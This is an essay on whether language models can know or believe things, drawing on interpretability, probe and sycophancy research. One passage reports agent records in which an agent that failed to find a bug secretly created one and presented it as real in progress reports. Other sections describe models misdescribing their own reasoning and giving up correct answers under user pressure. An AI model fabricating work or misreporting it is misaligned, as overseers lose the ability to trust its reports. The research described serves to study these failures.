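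When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before the model wrote "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model wrote "Rugby". They then divided the fuller patterns that represent concepts into a part made up of these word patterns, which accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

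Gurnee and colleagues also planted concepts while the model was reading the question and stopped before it replied. The model named the planted concept in most trials, which is hard to explain as a mere push towards writing a particular word. However, the researchers seem to have started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so this tested only whether it could name a concept, not whether it could notice one.

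When nothing was planted, the most likely answer was "elephant", which seems to be Claude's equivalent of "apple". But the pattern for "elephant" was already active while the model read the question, so an answer that seems invented may reflect real activity inside the model.

Even when a model can report some information, its report may differ from the information that guides its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

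In a similar experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own lines in the right place. The number of characters per line did not appear among the word patterns unless a question required it. When asked for the number, the model answered "46". The researchers could change that answer to "65" without affecting where the model broke its lines. If asked how it knew where to end a line, such a model could therefore give the wrong number even though it had been using the right one.

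A model's report of how it reached an answer is more likely to be correct when it got there through several steps. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 first had to identify the animal, and its pattern for "spider" became active although the word appeared nowhere in the text. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21 and 42 appeared before the one for 49. If it said that it had gone through 21 and 42, it would be right, though it might still be wrong about how it had added 4 and 17.

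The researchers also found that suppressing the word patterns hurt Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic less when the model could write out its steps. Presumably the written steps partly replaced the suppressed activity. Steps written before an answer are therefore better evidence of how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards, although the cosine example shows that they can still be wrong.

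It is less clear whether a model can report anything about how it recalls a single fact, such as the date of the Great Fire. According to Anthropic's summary of this research, recalling simple facts does not involve the word patterns. Consistent with that, suppressing the patterns barely changed scores on a multiple-choice test. But on a trivia quiz, where the model had to produce the answers itself, Sonnet 4.5 with the patterns suppressed scored well below the normal score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

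### How much people can report

People often misreport what is going on in their minds too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people make up explanations after the fact for what has influenced them. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but they said they had chosen it for its quality rather than its position.

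So Haiku's false account of its addition is a kind of mistake people make too. But a person who has just carried a 1 on paper can truthfully say so, because she remembers doing it. The nearest equivalent for a model is the steps it has already written in the conversation, which it can consult when asked.

### Knowing without being able to say how

Externalists hold that a belief can count as knowledge because of something the believer can't discover by reflection, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. A child who recognises her mother's voice on the phone knows who is calling, even if she can't say how she recognises it. In the same way, Haiku might know that 36 plus 59 is 95 because its method of adding is reliable, even though it describes that method wrongly.

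Cook Wilson would object that people who know something must be able to tell that they know it. Longworth finds this too demanding and cites Williamson's argument that someone can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it. Longworth also shows that being unable to recognise one's mistakes doesn't rule out being able to recognise one's knowledge. A sober man can tell that he is sober, even though a very drunk man may be unable to tell that he is drunk. Similarly, Haiku's failure to notice that it did not know Karpathy's papers does not show that it cannot tell when it does know something.

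However, reliability may not be enough. As Longworth explains, McDowell thinks that knowing something requires responding properly to reasons for and against it, even if those reasons could never add up to a proof. Someone who identifies a goldfinch by its red head and ignores the objection that woodpeckers have red heads too does not meet this requirement. A model could meet it without being able to describe its internal workings, but it would have to treat a good objection differently from a bad one.

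If externalists are right, asking a model "How do you know?" is a poor way to find out whether it knows, because it could explain something it knows badly or give a good explanation for a correct guess. Researchers can sometimes find the process that produced an answer, as they did for the sum, but they would also have to show that the process is reliable.

Asking a model "How do you know?" is still worthwhile, because it may reply with a proof or a source that the user can check. She can come to know that 36 plus 59 is 95 from the model's explanation, even if the explanation misdescribes how the model added the numbers.

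### Why a model believes something

"Why do you believe that?" is usually a request for reasons, and people's reasons can differ from the causes of their beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that the verdict against her friend was unjust and, when asked why, says that the main witness was unreliable. That may be a good reason, even if she would have accepted the same verdict against a stranger.

Ann's reason still matters because she has committed herself to it. Hacker points out that people who say they believe something endorse it and are answerable for it. Someone who finds no reason for a supposed belief and thinks it contrary to reason regards it as more like an obsessive thought. So if Ben shows Ann that the witness was reliable after all, she ought to reconsider the verdict or find another reason to doubt it.

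A model can easily produce good reasons for thinking that the verdict was unjust. A user can test whether its opinion depends on them by rebutting them. If she shows that the witness was reliable and the model becomes less critical of the verdict, doubt about the witness may have been a real reason for its opinion. But the model may only be agreeing with her, so she should also try a bad argument and see whether it changes the model's opinion just as much. Haiku's reasoning about the cosine fails this kind of test, because it changed to suit whatever figure the user gave.

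Austin noticed that people can have poor reasons for a belief and still believe it, and the same would be true of a model.

Training can also make the reasons a model would give affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with principles such as honesty. They did not train it on how to carry out the tasks. They then gave it 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect.

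They scored the reports for dishonesty on a scale from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the average rose to 0.22. The experiment tested conduct rather than belief, but it suggests that principles the model had learned to state when asked also affected its behavior even when it wasn't asked about them.

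## Whether models have attitudes for the adverbs to describe

A chatbot that writes "I firmly believe that the verdict was unjust" may only be reproducing phrasing it learned from human writing. "Firmly" is accurate only if the chatbot has a belief about the verdict and would not easily give it up. Researchers can look for evidence beyond the sentence itself by rewording the question, arguing with the model, or giving it a related decision to make. Nobody seems to have matched such checks to the adverbs used with "know" and "believe", so the matching below is only a proposal.

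### What each adverb would require

A model that firmly believed the verdict was unjust would keep saying so when a user reworded the question, returned to it after talking about something else, or asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason.

Someone who believes something dogmatically resists good evidence as well as pressure. A person who firmly believed that the verdict was unjust could change her mind when new DNA evidence shows that the defendant was guilty, but if she refuses, she is being dogmatic. So a test that only puts pressure on a model cannot distinguish a firm belief from a dogmatic one. It cannot even distinguish a model from a printed encyclopaedia, whose text stays the same however much people argue with it, so resistance to pressure suggests that something has beliefs only if it can also respond to evidence.

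A model's hesitation should show in its choices as well as its words. If a model writes that a mushroom is probably safe but it isn't sure, and then puts the mushroom in a recipe without a warning, it has hedged only in words. On Hacker's view that belief has no degrees, comparing words and choices in this way would check how certain the model is, not how strongly it believes.

To know a fact perfectly well, a model would need to be able to use it in many tasks, such as answering questions, making plans and noticing other people's mistakes. But people often say "knows perfectly well" about someone who is acting as if he didn't know. "He knows perfectly well that the shop is shut" might describe a man who has offered to go there to avoid washing the dishes. So a model that gives a wrong answer on one task may still know the fact perfectly well, if it had a motive or an instruction to give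 that answer.

"Passionately" is harder to test for. A model might use strong language about the verdict, keep bringing it up and refuse to change its mind, but strong language is easy to imitate, and refusing to change one's mind is firmness or dogmatism. Passion seems to add a feeling, or at least caring whether other people agree. A researcher could measure how much effort a model puts into persuading people, but a model instructed to campaign against the verdict might put in just as much. The measurement would show what the model was trying to achieve, but little about how it believed anything.

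### Probes that found something else

Early attempts to find beliefs in models looked at their internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two of these methods. One, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains probes on sentences that people have labelled true or false. These probes did badly on negated sentences. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, the new probes were right about negated facts only 53 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

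The other method, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives each sentence a number *p* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

(1 − *p*(positive) − *p*(negated))² + min{*p*(positive), *p*(negated)}²

The first part is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part is small when one of the numbers is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a probe could score perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Burns and colleagues had tried to rule this out, but on Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences the probes consistently did it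 anyway.

Even an accurate probe might not be detecting beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle believes. A probe could likewise be accurate by using information that the model uses differently or not at all. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore later required that a model use a representation before it could count as a belief. In 2023 they had concluded only that neither method had found beliefs, not that models have none.

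### Sixteen questions about one patient

A belief should also show in what a model decides. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the models predicted the results of social science experiments.

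The model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three asked how likely something was, for instance that the patient had the disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. If the model had a belief about the patient, a single number ought to explain all 16 answers. The researchers called this number *z*, and assumed that for each decision

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

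where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They estimated α and β separately for each decision and required β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always made the model more likely to say yes.

They then estimated *z* from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 per cent as predictive as all the other answers together, after correcting for chance. When such a model says it is unsure about a patient, its decisions usually reflect this.

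The researchers also framed the same decision in three ways. A model might be told to screen the patient if the risk was at least 10 per cent, to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test, or to decide whether to accept a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking, on average, when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), which here is also 10 per cent. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. This may not be a mistake, since people also avoid risk, but it means their choices depended on more than the probability they assigned to the disease. The strongest models treated the three versions almost alike.

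This is good evidence that capable models can be hesitant in more than words. It is weaker evidence that they believe anything, because a simple risk calculator connected to a rule for each decision would also produce 16 answers that a single number explains. Unlike such a calculator, the models showed a pattern that carried over between subjects. Decisions about patients and experiments, for example, helped to predict decisions about werewolves. Still, the researchers accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and deny that *z* is a belief. Nobody argued with the models, so the study didn't test whether they would have held to their answers.

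### Paris or London

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave models a reason to change their answers. They took factual questions that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer correctly and added a false answer to the prompt. One prompt was "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The right answer is Paris.

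As the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the researchers recorded the internal activity at many points. They inserted each recording into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They subtracted the share of points at which London was present from the share for Paris, so a positive score means the right answer was present more often and a negative score means the false one was. The table gives the median scores for 300 questions.

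| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
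| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the models were not just responding to the word "London". Both models sensibly gave more weight to an encyclopaedia than to Reddit. But for Gemma, even an anonymous Reddit post made the false answer dominant on a typical question that it could answer correctly by itself. For Llama, the right answer stayed ahead throughout.

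Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the internal activity for whichever answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the expected direction between 66.7 and 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the model's final answer stayed the same, so the answer itself may have changed less often.

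It is less clear whether the model believes the dominant answer. Someone who thinks "She says London, but I'm fairly sure it was Paris" has London in mind without believing that Auriol worked there. The researchers averaged over the whole of the reasoning to reduce this problem, but a model will probably spend longer on a false claim it has to respond to than on a passing mention. A model can also follow the instruction to treat the user as authoritative by writing "London" whatever it believes. The study shows that assertions, sources and instructions change which answer a model mainly considers, and that this affects what it says. Whether its belief also changes depends on what it does with the answer.

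### Evidence and pressure

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?" The models seem not to have believed those answers "firmly", though they may have had some reason to change them. A teacher who asks a pupil "Are you sure?" has usually seen a mistake, and a model that has learned from human conversation may take the question as a hint. Some of the changes may also have been corrections.

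*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports on eleven frontier models and concludes that the rate at which a model changes its answers means little without knowing how it was measured. The models' ranking by how often they gave way to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they gave way to a bare challenge. So a model may hold an answer firmly against one kind of pressure but not another. When a question has a right answer, the usual rate also fails to distinguish between a model correcting itself and a model giving in.

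*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes yielding without support, in which a model gives up a right answer when the user offers no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. The paper warns that training a model to stop yielding without support can also make it worse at updating rationally.

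*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) measured how evidence and pressure affect a model's responses to the same claim, which might be that a patient should receive antibiotics. Each of the 36 scenarios had four versions, containing relevant evidence, pressure, both or neither. The pressure came from someone, such as a manager or customer, who wanted a particular conclusion but offered no relevant fact. For each version, the model gave a probability for the claim, chose whether to support it, and recommended how strongly to act on it.

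They scored the choices and recommendations by comparing repeated answers in pairs. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of pairs in which adding the evidence or pressure moved the answer towards the conclusion it favoured, minus the share in which the answer moved away. When Qwen3-8B chose whether to support a claim, evidence scored 0.35 and pressure 0.12. When it recommended an action, evidence scored −0.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and pressure scored 0.18. A user who saw only the model's choices about claims, which responded mainly to evidence, would have overestimated how well it would resist the manager's pressure when recommending an action.

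Llama 3.1 8B resisted pressure better when choosing, with a score of 0.02, but pressure moved its probabilities by an average of 8.6 points in the opposite direction from the one demanded. Its choices also varied without pressure. When the researchers asked every question about choices three times in identical words, Llama gave the same answer all three times in only 48.6 per cent of cases, compared with 97.9 per cent for Qwen. Its resistance to pressure therefore does not show that its answers were firm.

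Telling a model to ignore pressure did not reliably make it firm either. With such an instruction, Gemma 3 12B moved its probabilities less in the direction demanded but more overall, because it sometimes moved them the opposite way, which is still a response to the pressure. These results from small models may not hold for larger ones, but the same comparison would work for any model.

How firmly a model holds a belief may also depend on what else it believes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models and found that introducing unfamiliar, artificially generated statements often made them retract more than half of their beliefs. Familiar fictional statements generally led to fewer retractions.

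Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, distinguish the strength of a belief from its stability. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as

γ(*P*) = the proportion of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*.

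Here *x* ranges over everything the model doesn't disbelieve, Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest probability the model gives to anything it believes. They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models. They then paired beliefs that were equally strong but differed in stability, and had a user dispute each belief three times.

The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the combinations they could have been due to chance. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad also point out that a wrong belief that resisted all evidence against it would be very stable. Their measure therefore detects a property that firm and dogmatic beliefs share.

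### Who made the Infiniti QX?

One question in the study of Paris and London was who made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car. If a model answers "Nissan" however a user words the question, it has shown that it has the answer, but not that it would stick to it.

Now the user writes that, according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Fiat made the car, and asks again. If the model answers "Fiat", that is not necessarily a sign of weakness. An encyclopaedia is a good source, and someone with only a vague memory of the car ought to defer to it. The model may also have taken the question to be about what the encyclopaedia says. The word "firmly" would be much harder to defend if the model gave the same answer because of an anonymous Reddit post, and harder still if it did so because the user asked "Are you sure?"

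The user then mentions that her own QX needs a new part and asks which dealer to ring. If the model sends her to Fiat, it has accepted the false claim, at least for now. If it sends her to Nissan, it had the right answer throughout and was going along with her. A person who behaved like this would know perfectly well who made the car, in the same sense as the man avoiding the washing-up. The model might instead put the chance that Nissan made the car at 60 per cent and advise her to check the manual before ordering anything. "Hesitantly" would then apply, because both its advice and its words would show the doubt.

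"Dogmatically" is difficult to test with this claim because Nissan did make the car. Any strong evidence that it didn't would have to be fake, and a model that rejected it might be right to do so. A better test would show the model genuine evidence against something it gets wrong, as the definition of rational updating requires.

Judging by the actual figures, "firmly" does not fit Gemma's answers to questions like this one, since an unsupported assertion usually made the wrong answer dominant. It fits Llama's better, though the right answer's lead fell by about two thirds. Neither model had to give advice about a spare part, so we cannot tell from the figures whether Gemma still knew perfectly well who made the car. The figures are also medians, and a model may hold some facts much more firmly than others.

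### Whose belief it would be

If a model says "Nissan" in one conversation and "Fiat" in another, someone who thinks it has beliefs can say that each conversation has its own belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested something close to this. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same patient's case five separate times, and were asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so a model's reasoning could lead it to somewhat different opinions about the same patient. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so the conversations also had something in common, presumably because they used the same network.

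If the belief belongs to the conversation, "firmly" can describe only how an answer fares within that conversation, because there would be no belief that outlasts it. Even within the conversation, the belief may change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts a belief as having shifted if either the model's stated view or its choice of action changes as the context grows. The context may be an attempt at persuasion or just material the model has read while doing research. A change after reading would count against firmness only if the material was irrelevant, since one would hope that relevant material changes a model's beliefs. Du and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept false claims written in formal or commanding language, which is a clearer case of influence that has nothing to do with evidence.

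Others would assign the belief to the assistant character. This is useful when a model plays someone else, since an actor need not share his character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models playing characters with the outlook of another historical period. The models' internal representation of what is true changed, but only partially. Simply acting would have changed only their words, and sincerely adopting new beliefs would have changed the representation completely, so the models were doing neither.

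Appealing to the assistant character does not help to explain sycophancy, however. When a chatbot abandons a right answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", no one has asked it to play another character, so it is the assistant that changes its answer. If the belief was the assistant's, the assistant did not hold it firmly.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, is more sceptical. He argues that models lack unified beliefs and the stable internal state that humanlike understanding would need, and that people should use words like "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles. Under that restriction, someone could still say that a model holds an answer firmly against bare challenges, as long as they specified the model and the kind of challenge. But his claim that models lack unified beliefs is hard to judge without knowing how much unity he means. The best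 models' answers about a single patient were unified enough for one number to predict most of them.

### People change with context too

Human beliefs are not perfectly steady either. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently between the same options depending on how the options are described. Levinstein and Herrmann mention this when they discuss how hard it is to find out what a model thinks apart from any prompt. Some economists have replied to Tversky and Kahneman that the participants may have treated the wording as information, and models may do the same. Some people also agree with whoever spoke last, and we call them easily led without denying that they have beliefs.

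So a model could have beliefs even if it held few of them firmly. But the comparison with people is limited. A person might defer to an encyclopaedia about who made a car, but she will not change her mind about where she works because of an anonymous post. Her steadiest beliefs are tied to things she sees and does every day, and a model that only answers questions has nothing quite like that. Most of this research also compares models with one another rather than with people, so nobody can say how much less steady models are than people on the same questions.

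People also remember what they have said. If Ann tells Ben on Monday that the verdict was unjust and tells someone else on Tuesday that it was fair, she has either changed her mind or misled one of them, and Ben can ask her which. A model that gives the same two answers in separate conversations may have done neither, because the second conversation may include nothing from the first. If Ben asks the model to explain the difference, it can only interpret its first answer as it would a stranger's.
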